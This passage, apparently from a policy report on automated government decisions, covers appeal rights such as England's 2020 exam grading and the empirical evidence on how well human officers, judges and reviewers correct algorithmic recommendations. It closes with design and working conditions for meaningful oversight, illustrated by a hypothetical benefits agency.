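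In a large class, then, only the teacher's ranking distinguished one student from another. But according to the *Executive summary* (2020) of Ofqual's report, the model gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting current and past entries together. Teachers tended to be optimistic, so results in some subjects with small classes went up considerably.

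Ofqual's *Extraordinary regulatory framework* allowed appeals on three grounds: the exam board had not followed its procedure, it had used the wrong data, or it had made an administrative error in issuing the result. Only schools could appeal, so students had to persuade their school to do it. JCQ (2020), which represents the exam boards, required the head of the school to authorise the appeal. The boards charged a fee for each stage and refunded it if the appeal succeeded, unless the school had made the mistake.

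In its *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020), Ofqual told students that nobody could appeal against a teacher's grade or ranking. Its reasons were that nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge how a student would have done in an exam, and that moving one student up the ranking would move others down, who would then need a chance to appeal too. Students who suspected bias could complain of malpractice, but they needed evidence of something specific or surprising, not just a disappointing grade.

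Ofqual's reasons have some merit, because without an exam a reviewer had little independent evidence of what a student could do. But under its rules, students couldn't challenge the one input about them individually unless the school had made a clerical mistake or somebody had behaved improperly.

The "wrong data" ground was wider than it sounds. A school that was willing to make the case could argue that its past results were a poor guide to this year's, for instance because it had started admitting boys as well as girls or because a flood had disrupted an earlier year. It could also point to a very able student whose likely result was out of line with the school's history. But nobody could argue that the formula was unsuitable, or that a student's grade was wrong even though the exam board had applied the formula correctly to the right data.

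The formula was bound to do that to some students. When Ofqual tested it on 2019 results, leaving out very small groups, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the true result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That is reasonable for a statistical model, but a single grade can decide whether a student gets into university.

Because the appeal was so narrow, someone needed to check unusual results before students received them. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review of the grading models in all four parts of the UK, found that there was limited human review of individual results before results day and that regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems. In England, at least, the regulator was relying on appeals to catch errors of prediction, although the procedure was designed mainly for clerical and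 data errors.

On 17 August, four days after A-level students received their results, Ofqual abandoned the approach. According to Pearson (2020), one of the exam boards, students would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade. Fixing the problem took a rule change for all students, and the appeals process played little part.

The final statistics don't show how the original appeals process would have coped, because the change of rule had already given most students a reason not to appeal. The official figures in *Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project qualifications* (2021) show 3,625 appeals for the 2019/20 school year, of which 83% succeeded. Appeals changed 4,890 grades out of 6.1 million. Of the appeals, 3,310 concerned mistakes that schools had made in their own data, and only 115 argued that a school's past results were a poor guide. The high success rate mainly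 suggests that schools brought cases that fitted the grounds.

In 2021, with exams cancelled again, teachers decided the grades without a model, and the appeals process changed too. Teachers were supposed to show students beforehand which evidence they would use. Every student had a right to appeal, including on the ground that the teacher's choice of evidence or the grade itself was unreasonable. *Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project qualifications* (2022) reports 16,090 appeals, of which 36% succeeded, and 6,200 changed grades. The statisticians warn against comparing the two years, because the systems were so different. Still, more grades changed than in 2020 even though the success rate was less than half as high, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of how many errors an appeals process corrects. Students did not get a fresh decision in 2021, because exam boards left a grade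 alone if it was a reasonable judgement, even if they might have chosen another.

### Designing for appeals before buying the system

By results day in 2020, it was too late to design a better appeal. After a January 2024 workshop with US officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates, Landau and colleagues made 17 recommendations to prevent this by building "contestability", the ability to challenge a decision effectively, into a system's design. They asked the federal government to adopt binding standards, building on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The recommendations have no legal force, but agencies in any country can use them as a checklist.

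Before building an automated system, an agency should tell the public that it is considering one and consult them, so that people can challenge the whole idea before the system affects thousands of claimants. It should seriously consider not automating. If it goes ahead, it should choose a technique that claimants and their representatives can understand, and keep the ability to stop using the system if it turns out to be too hard to challenge. Landau and colleagues acknowledge that stopping is difficult, because by then the agency will have spent a lot of money.

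During development, the agency should involve the people it will make decisions about and lawyers who handle their cases. It should also test the appeal with realistic examples before launch. The benefits agency could put a namesake's payslip into a test file, let the system recommend suspension, and see whether a reviewer following the proposed rules finds the mistake. It could do the same for every row of the map. If the reviewers can't find an error the agency planted, claimants probably won't find such errors either.

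Once the system is running, the agency has to be able to reproduce a past decision when a claimant challenges it, so it needs to keep old versions of the model and their settings. A reviewer could then remove the namesake's payslip, rerun the claim, and see whether the recommendation changes. Stewart would also let the people affected run such tests themselves, by changing inputs and observing the result without seeing inside the model. These tests would help with errors in the first three stages, but they can't show whether the threshold was sensible.

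Landau and colleagues also want agencies to monitor how often people challenge decisions, since a high rate may mean that the system is faulty. A low rate is harder to interpret, because people may have given up. Landau and colleagues point out that people on low incomes often can't afford a lawyer or take time off work to deal with the paperwork.

If the legal test for a treatment is "medical necessity", a program may check a handful of factors that usually indicate it. One recommendation is that patients must be able to show necessity in other ways, and reviewers must be free to accept that evidence. Similarly, at the benefits agency, a claimant with an unusual household might meet the legal test because of circumstances that no field in the system covers. A reviewer who considers only the system's factors will miss this, however carefully they work.

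The recommendations apply to software that supports a decision as well as software that makes one. Landau and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who may approve only applicants with credit scores above 580. When the officer turns down somebody with a score of 580, the algorithm has effectively made the decision. An agency that follows this advice would design the same appeal whether or not an officer signs off on each suspension, and wouldn't have to argue whether the officer's involvement was meaningful.

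Procurement may be the most important stage for a public body, because a contractor often builds the system and sometimes runs it. Landau and colleagues say that tenders and contracts must require contestability as a core feature, and that contractors shouldn't be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrecy. They also want federal officials to impose the same requirement on states that run federal programmes, and on private companies whose products, such as credit scores, the government uses in decisions about individuals.

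The benefits agency can turn the map into contract terms. The supplier would have to record the score, the threshold and the model version for each recommendation, keep old versions available for as long as claimants can appeal, and give reviewers and tribunals access to all of this. It would also have to fix a matching fault within a set time after a reviewer reports it. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. Afterwards, it may have to pay the supplier for each change, or may find that the records no longer exist.

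### Rules, standards and entitlements

An agency that knows which errors its appeal must reach still has to decide how tightly to define the process. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, classify contestation procedures along two axes. The first runs from rules, which fix the content in advance, to standards, which somebody has to interpret in each case. The second runs from laws that mainly provide a procedure to laws that also give people a substantive right, meaning a claim to a particular outcome if the facts are on their side. This gives four types, each with an existing example:

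| | Mainly a procedure | Also a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | US copyright law sets out the steps for removing material from a website and for objecting to the removal | The US Fair Credit Billing Act lists the billing errors that a cardholder can dispute and sets deadlines for resolving them |
| Standard | The GDPR lets people contest a solely automated decision but doesn't say how | The EU's "right to be forgotten" lets people have search results about them removed, subject to a balance with the public interest |

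Rules take less work to apply to thousands of cases, and an outsider can check whether an organisation has followed them. But a fixed list of errors covers only those its writers foresaw, as the 2020 grades showed. A standard can cover errors nobody foresaw, but it gives the organisation a lot of room to decide what counts as a valid challenge, and claimants may not know what they have to prove.

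The benefits agency could set strict rules for deadlines, which records the claimant receives and who may act as reviewer, while leaving the grounds of appeal open. Open grounds are workable there because social security law already defines who is entitled to the benefit, which gives the reviewer a standard to check the decision against. But a landlord usually has no duty to accept any particular tenant, so a rejected applicant could have a flawless hearing and still be refused, unless the law limits the landlord's reasons for refusing.

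### A human in every case or only on appeal

The agency's case officers look at all 10,000 recommendations. The agency could instead let the system suspend payments and use its staff only for appeals. The argument for this draws on how courts work. An appeal court sees a small fraction of cases, after somebody else has decided them, and can give each one more thought. Similarly, software would make every first decision, and human experts would handle disputed cases, where they can apply moral or legal reasoning and consider facts that are hard to quantify. This would keep much of the efficiency of automation while providing a check on errors. Supporters have developed the idea mainly for medicine, including the allocation of donor organs.

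The analogy with courts is imperfect because a trial court has normally let both sides speak before anyone appeals. In the benefits system, nobody has heard from the claimant about the suspension, so the appeal is in effect the first hearing, and it takes place after the money has stopped.

That is an argument for earlier human involvement, but it doesn't establish a general right to it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq considers four possible justifications for such a right: that humans are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machines don't give properly reasoned or individual decisions, and that automation harms society more widely. Huq concludes that none supports a general right. Humans also design these systems and are involved in using them, so the disagreement is often more about when a human takes part than whether one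 does.

Huq describes one case where a person caught an automated system's mistake and another where human judgement did worse than the algorithm it replaced. In Arkansas, an error in an automated background check led to a woman being denied housing assistance, and it came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement, which found far fewer. The official in Arkansas could check facts about one person, whereas finding pipes meant making predictions across a whole city, a task better suited to a statistical tool.

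Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", and thinks it would usually deal better with concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. In the ordinary statistical sense, a system is well calibrated if the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Such a right would be valuable at the model and threshold stages, where individual appeals are weak. But even if the benefits agency's 10,000 recommendations were perfectly calibrated at 80%, 2,000 of them would be wrong. A claimant with somebody else's payslip on her file would still need a person to remove it.

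Keeping a human in every case can also create false confidence. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to do what algorithms do badly and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. A person and a machine affect each other's work, so the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. An officer who reads a file without a recommendation might notice that the payslip has the wrong address, but may see the same payslip as confirmation if the system has already said that the claimant has undeclared earnings. Crootof, Kaminski and Price therefore want regulators to consider the whole arrangement, including the software's design, the officer's working conditions and the organisation around them, as regulators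 already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

The cost of each option also depends on how long the human spends on each appeal. Suppose the agency receives 350 appeals a year and each takes three hours.

| Option | Staff hours a year | What the time buys | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes on each of 10,000 recommendations | 500 | A quick look for obvious mistakes | Claimants whose problem takes longer to find |
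| 30 minutes on each of 10,000 recommendations | 5,000 | A proper reading of the file and a check of the main records | Claimants whose missing facts aren't on file |
| 3 hours on each of 350 appeals | 1,050 | A conversation with the claimant, new evidence and a fresh decision | Everybody who doesn't appeal |

Appeals cost about a fifth as much as a 30-minute review of every recommendation and give each case six times as much review time. But appeals alone would correct at most 350 of the 2,000 errors, and only if everyone who appealed had been wrongly suspended and won. At least 1,650 people would keep losing money they were entitled to, possibly including many of those least able to cope with the paperwork.

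The comparison changes when we count hours per error corrected. Each correction would take three hours if every appeal succeeded, and two and a half if officers spending 30 minutes per case found all 2,000 wrong recommendations. Officers would have to find at least 1,667 of them, or 83%, to match the appeals, and in practice they may find far fewer. With three minutes per case, they would need to find only 167, or about 8%. So even a brief look can be worth the time, provided that officers catch some errors and don't cancel out the benefit by overriding good recommendations. It can't replace the appeal, though, because some relevant facts aren't in the file.

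The agency can vary the time it spends on each case, using the map to judge where more time would help most. Officers are well placed to catch bad matches. Suppose the software matched 1,000 of the flagged claims to outside records by name alone. Spending 30 minutes on each of those and three minutes on each of the other 9,000 would take 950 hours. With the 350 appeals, the total would be 2,000 hours, less than half the 5,000 hours needed to give every recommendation 30 minutes and hear no appeals. This only works if the agency records how the software made each match, which it would need to do for the appeals anyway.

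## How often people correct the algorithms they oversee

Studies in job centres, courts, child protection agencies and laboratories have tested how well people catch an algorithm's mistakes. In the studies that compared people with the algorithm directly, most people did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, though a minority did better. The most encouraging results come from settings where people had information the system lacked.

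### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022), the best-known sceptic of human oversight, surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty only restrict "solely" automated decisions. The rest call for some human discretion or for "meaningful" oversight.

Green argues that people can't reliably do what policies on meaningful oversight require of them. These policies usually require that the human be able to override the system, understand it and weigh its output against other information. People with the power to override tend to use it in the wrong cases. Explanations can make them trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Seeing a score also changes what people pay attention to. In simulated court cases, judges, law students and members of the public who saw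 a risk score gave risk more weight relative to the other factors they were supposed to consider.

Green also argues that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can praise an algorithm's accuracy when introducing it, then point to the human overseer when somebody objects. Austria's employment service, for example, called its algorithm objective and precise, but also described it as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it makes no difference, and that if it does, it brings back the errors and biases that worried the court.

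Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm. If an agency trusts a system only if staff override it often, Green thinks the agency should improve the system or drop it.

Green's article first circulated in 2021, before several of the larger field studies. Those studies mostly test whether people catch errors. Green also argues that oversight rules can make governments less careful about what they buy. That claim is much harder to test, and the support for it still consists mainly of examples.

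### Poland: overrides in 0.58% of cases

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered answers to 16 questions. The software took eight more answers from its records and calculated a profile. About a third of people were assigned the profile for those with the least "employment potential", which shut them out of most programmes. They had no right of appeal, so the counsellor's power to change the profile was the only individual safeguard.

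In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report ministry data showing that counsellors changed the software's profile of an unemployed person in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, whereas accepting it required no explanation. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes.

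The counsellors didn't necessarily believe the software, although their behaviour looks like automation bias. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were reluctant to override it even though they were critical of it. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) attributes such behaviour to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology. If that is right, telling staff to be more sceptical would achieve little, because many were sceptical already.

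The 0.58% also understates the counsellors' influence, because they could steer the result by choosing which answers to enter. The form's 22 reasons for having trouble finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people without an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile, whatever the score would have been. In the statistics, these cases look like agreement with the algorithm. The unemployed person couldn't see which boxes the counsellor had ticked, so these choices were even harder to challenge than an open override.

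The Polish figures show how often counsellors overrode the software, but not whether they were right to.

### Sweden and the US bail courts: frequent overrides, often mistaken

Sweden's employment service has better data. Its algorithm predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months, and recommends either searching independently or joining a programme such as coaching or training. A case officer sees the recommendation but not the score, and meets the jobseeker remotely before deciding. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 officers about people who became unemployed in 2022. The officers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases.

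It is difficult to tell whether they were right, because nobody knows whether a person who joined a programme would have found a job without it. Rambjer addresses this by using the way appointments are booked. Jobseekers pick a time slot and get whichever officer is free, so all officers see similar people, but some officers leave 71% of them to search independently and others 97%. Rambjer uses this variation to estimate how many of the people the algorithm chose for independent search would have found work by themselves. An officer beats the algorithm if more of the officer's choices find jobs when both leave the same share of people to search independently.

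Only 20% of officers did better than the algorithm, although about 71% did better than chance. On average, the employment rate among the people officers left to search for work alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than under the algorithm. Compared with no overrides, the average override rate also seems to have lowered overall full-time employment after six months by about 1.4 percentage points. The estimate after 12 months was smaller and not statistically significant.

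The algorithm classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, when guessing would have got 57%, and the agency updated it in 2023 because of its poor performance. But the officers may also have had other aims, because the agency wanted them to consider who would benefit from a programme as well as who was at risk, and to take jobseekers' wishes into account. Rambjer thinks these different aims explain part of the gap, though the officers' choices did not raise employment either.

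Judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial show a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges in one US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. So Green is right about most of the people in these two studies, but it is too strong to say that people can't correct algorithms.

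People often imagine the human as the merciful part of the arrangement. But Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people in order to detain them. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac which found that if judges had followed the algorithm's recommendations, far fewer people would have been locked up, with no loss of public safety. The Swedish officers overrode 54% of the recommendations to offer a programme, but only 9% of those to let someone search alone. (Rambjer often had to infer the decision from whether a programme started within three months, so some of these "overrides" may just be delays.)

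Police can err in the opposite direction, by overestimating an algorithm's accuracy. Green reports that officers using live facial recognition in London judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

### What these override rates would mean for the benefits agency

At the benefits agency, 2,000 of the 10,000 recommendations to suspend payment are wrong. Overriding one of these removes an error, but overriding a correct recommendation adds one, because the agency keeps paying somebody whose payment it should have suspended.

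| What officers do | Overrides | Correct | Mistaken | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Override at the Polish rate, always correctly | 58 | 58 | 0 | 1,942 |
| Override at the Swedish rate, at random | 1,350 | 270 | 1,080 | 2,810 |
| Override at the Swedish rate, correctly half the time | 1,350 | 675 | 675 | 2,000 |
| Override at the Swedish rate, always correctly | 1,350 | 1,350 | 0 | 650 |

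At the Polish rate, officers leave nearly all the errors in place even if every override is correct. At the Swedish rate, they could remove two thirds of the errors or increase them by 40%. They reduce the number of errors only if more than half of their overrides are correct, which takes some skill when only one recommendation in five is wrong.

The agency may consider it worse to stop a payment wrongly than to continue one wrongly. If a wrongful stop is *w* times as bad, overriding does more good than harm when the share of overrides that are correct exceeds 1/(1 + *w*), which is a third if *w* is 2. If *w* is 4, the break-even point is a fifth, and officers could reach that by overriding at random. But in that case the agency would do no worse if it ignored all the system's recommendations.

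### Uneven overriding

Overrides can treat some groups worse than others, even if they improve accuracy on average. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that a mistake harms the judge less when there is a recommendation, because the judge can point to the tool if a released defendant commits another crime.

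Some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. This can happen even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, when the judges who follow lenient advice mostly see white defendants and the judges who ignore it mostly see Black defendants. Auditing judges one at a time would miss this. Green also cites studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

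Albright's explanation fits how judges behave before elections. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. Earlier research had suggested that people who must account for their decisions are less prone to automation bias, but the extra scrutiny seems to have moved these judges towards the decision that was safest for themselves.

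In Sweden, the algorithm was biased in favour of immigrants, recommending programmes to them more often than their job prospects justified. Officers partly corrected this by giving more places to people born in Sweden, but this lowered employment among the Swedish-born and didn't change immigrants' employment.

### Two trials in child protection

Randomised trials in US child protection provide the strongest evidence against a wholly pessimistic reading of Green. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether workers could see an algorithm's output when choosing which of 4,681 cases to investigate. Access to the output reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and led the agency to put fewer Black children under surveillance. Workers with access shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm but did not follow the tool mechanically.

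In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report similar results from Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Over 14 months and 4,752 referrals, supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

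These trials compared people who had a score with people who didn't, while the Swedish and bail studies compared people who had a recommendation with the algorithm acting alone. The results don't contradict each other, because a tool can improve human decisions even if the humans make its recommendations worse. An agency deciding whether to introduce a system needs the comparison with unaided staff. To find out whether its officers' overrides are useful, it needs the comparison with the algorithm. The child protection trials are encouraging evidence for using scores, but they don't show that the workers caught the algorithm's mistakes.

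### Laboratory experiments

In an experiment, researchers can decide which recommendations are wrong and see what people do without any advice. Psychologists have used experiments to identify two kinds of error in automation bias. People make an omission error when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and a commission error when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. An officer at the benefits agency makes a commission error by confirming a suspension when a letter on file explains the extra earnings. Omission errors would occur among the 90,000 claims the system didn't flag.

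*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the opposite failure, algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgement even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

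One group of professionals chose without help. A second saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference to how often people followed the advice, which Gaudeul and colleagues put at 55% for both models. Random choices would have matched the advice about half the time, so its influence was weak, but it still changed who was successful. Professionals without a model favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model, which also led to discrimination against Italians. Most participants would have earned more by always following either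 model.

Skill at arithmetic is a poor proxy for job performance, and no one's career was at stake. Still, the participants were experienced and had been told about the problem, and their oversight didn't prevent it. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the algorithm.

Reviewers may also show selective adherence, accepting advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several experiments that found this, including one in which frontline officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. An officer who already suspects a claimant of cheating would then treat a recommendation to suspend as confirmation, and might look harder for a reason to override the same recommendation about a more sympathetic claimant. The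 Joint Research Centre's own results are mixed. Its professionals followed the generic model more when they shared its preferences, but their preferences influenced their choices about as much without a model as with one.

Practice may not teach people to disregard poor recommendations. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers described an experiment in which people did not learn to do so, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Officers at the benefits agency could find it even harder to learn, because they may never hear that they wrongly confirmed a suspension.

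Nearly all of these systems produced a score, a grade or a category. A language model can also write a fluent justification for its recommendation. This might make errors harder to catch, given Green's evidence that explanations can increase people's trust in bad advice, but it could also expose a factual mistake that would not be visible from a score alone.

### When the person knows something the system doesn't

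The main reply to Green is that human review can work if the person has relevant information that the system lacks. At a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a glitch caused the software to display some wrong scores. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. This was probably because they had heard the caller's account, which the score didn't reflect. Their decisions also had substantially smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the algorithm alone would have produced. Green acknowledged an earlier study of the same tool as an exception.

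The Joint Research Centre's researchers deliberately gave the models only attributes that the professionals could see too. Their experiment therefore tested whether people restrain a biased model when they have the same facts, not whether they can contribute new ones. The professionals thought their value lay in assessing an applicant's particular situation.

The Swedish officers had extra information because they spoke to every jobseeker, but most still did worse than the algorithm. They did better in one group of cases, where an officer kept someone out of a programme, citing a high chance of finding work. Those people found jobs 6.8 percentage points more often than the average jobseeker would have without a programme. There were few such cases, and the officers who gave this reason may not be typical, but the result suggests that officers can use what they learn in a meeting when they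 apply it to a specific question.

The kind of judgment an officer makes probably matters as well. Spotting the wrong address on a payslip settles a question of fact, whereas suspecting that a claimant is dishonest is a prediction, usually made with less data than the model has. The evidence from bail and job centres concerns predictions, which people make poorly. It is less relevant to checking whether a record belongs to the right person, which is much of what the benefits agency needs officers to do. Even for these checks, Michigan's experience with MIDAS is a reason for caution, since many of the fraud findings that a human had reviewed were still wrong.

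### From case officers to reviewers

Almost all of this evidence is about people making the first decision. Green also applies it to human intervention afterwards, and concludes that such intervention is unlikely to improve decisions in most settings. This is because a reviewer who can override an automated decision will misjudge it much as a case officer would.

That is an inference, and there are reasons to think reviewers could do better. The claimant can supply the missing facts, and the reviewer may have hours for a case instead of minutes. Wrongly suspended claimants are also probably more likely to appeal than those who know the agency is right, so errors should be more common among appealed decisions than among all decisions. If more than half of the appealed decisions were wrong, a reviewer who overturned them at random would reduce the number of errors, whereas a case officer who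 overturned decisions at random would increase it.

Other differences make a reviewer's job harder. To overturn a decision, the reviewer has to contradict both the algorithm and the colleague who confirmed its recommendation. A reviewer who only rereads the file also lacks the advantage of new information, so the results for case officers probably apply almost unchanged.

There is little direct evidence of how often reviewers correct algorithms. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) examines how the choice of decision-makers affects whether the people concerned think a process is fair. Perceived fairness matters for one of the purposes of review, but people can be satisfied with a process that leaves an error in their case uncorrected. Success rates on appeal don't show how often reviewers correct errors either, because they depend on which cases people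 are allowed to bring, as with England's 2020 grades. To find out whether reviewers correct the algorithm, researchers would have to give them disputed cases in which the right answer is already known, and show the algorithm's output to only half the reviewers.

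## Working conditions that let a person disagree with the algorithm

Polish job-centre counsellors could override the profiling software, and many distrusted it, but they changed fewer than 1% of profiles. The power to disagree achieves little if using it takes up officers' time or gets them into trouble. An organisation can change those conditions, as well as what officers know about a case and see on the screen. Most advice on how to do this is based on judgement. Experiments give some support for making people think before they accept an output and for not rushing them, but mostly in simplified tasks.

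*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), is a detailed guide to these choices. The AP consulted on this draft in March 2025 and announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Both versions have four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The draft consists of examples and questions, and the AP says it isn't a checklist. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists much the same topics in the final version, including manageable workloads and genuine authority to override. The AP wrote the draft for case officers but considers it relevant to people who intervene after a decision too.

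In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS challenges 12 assumptions that organisations make when they add human oversight to a system. Two are about the technology, namely that it will meet only the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven are about how people and systems work together, including that a recommendation doesn't influence the officer, that explanations improve oversight, and that a human can make up for a poor system. The other three are that officers know what to do, can do it, and have intentions that suit the role. The EDPS mostly supports its criticism with cases in which an assumption failed, which show what can go wrong but not how much any remedy helps.

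### Human: facts the system lacks

An officer who sees only the data the algorithm used has little to add. The AP warns that a decision could still count as solely automated if officers have no room to consider other factors. It gives the examples of an address field left blank because the person's address is protected, and a warehouse worker who clocked in late because of a dentist's appointment.

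The benefits agency could show officers the original records, let them correct the data, or have them phone the claimant. Results from the Allegheny County hotline, where workers had heard the caller's account, are some field evidence for this. But ten-minute calls about all 10,000 recommendations would take 1,667 hours a year. Claimants may also find the questions intrusive, and data protection law limits what the agency may collect.

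The agency could also have the officer assess something different from what the system assesses. In one of the AP's examples, a delivery company's algorithm uses the customer's rating to determine whether a complaint about a driver needs investigating, while a person judges whether the complaint is specific and serious. The company decides only after both steps. People and software with different weaknesses can offset each other's errors. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the algorithm reduced surveillance of Black children, and the workers prevented some of the extra surveillance of Hispanic children that the algorithm would have caused.

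Officers also need to know which grounds the agency accepts for overriding the algorithm. The AP describes an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities but starts to doubt this because an algorithm gave the applicant a 9. It is hard to defend an impression against a precise number. The agency could list accepted grounds, such as a payslip that belongs to somebody else, as long as officers can add their own. This recommendation is a judgement, but following it would take little effort.

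### Technology and design: judging before the output appears

People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In their second estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier figure 0.55.

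Without time pressure, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. But one genetic test depends on whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of the sample. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert followed the AI from the right side of that threshold to the wrong side. Only 29 estimates moved from wrong to right. Some experts might have changed their estimates anyway, and the study can't rule this out because no group did the task twice without the AI.

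One remedy for overreliance on an algorithm is to have officers record their own view before they see its output. This is a type of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on an AI significantly more than explanations did. However, it mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, and people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much friction can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

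People can also be asked to reflect on the output after they see it. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. The evidence for requiring people to think in some way is therefore better than the evidence for most of the other measures, but we can't infer from it how many errors the benefits agency would avoid.

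One drawback of an independent first judgement is that officers who commit themselves early may defend their own mistakes. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question and then saw the AI's answer. When the two differed, the odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, which would lower an even chance of switching to 37%. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, but it controlled for whether each answer was right, so confident people seem to have stuck to their answers for reasons other than being correct.

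If a first judgement takes ten minutes, requiring one for every recommendation would take the agency 1,667 hours, while requiring one only for the 1,000 claims that the software matched to outside records by name alone would take 167 hours. But an officer whose queue contains only flagged claims knows what the system recommended before opening the file. The AP suggests adding random cases that the algorithm didn't select. If the agency added 1,000 unflagged claims, 91% of the queue would still be flagged, so officers could easily guess the output. They would at least know that some claims in the queue had raised no suspicion, and they might find some of the errors among the 90,000 claims that nobody otherwise checks. The drawback is that officers would look into the affairs of 1,000 more people.

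### Technology and design: scores and uncertainty

A risk score of 0.5 means little to officers who don't know what it measures or how it compares with other scores. The AP also warns that showing a score in red can suggest guilt, and that a list sorted alphabetically by city may lead to more investigations of people in Amsterdam than of people in Zoetermeer. It suggests naming the specific risk, such as theft or vandalism, instead of giving one general score. These precautions are easy to take, but they rest on general knowledge of how people read screens.

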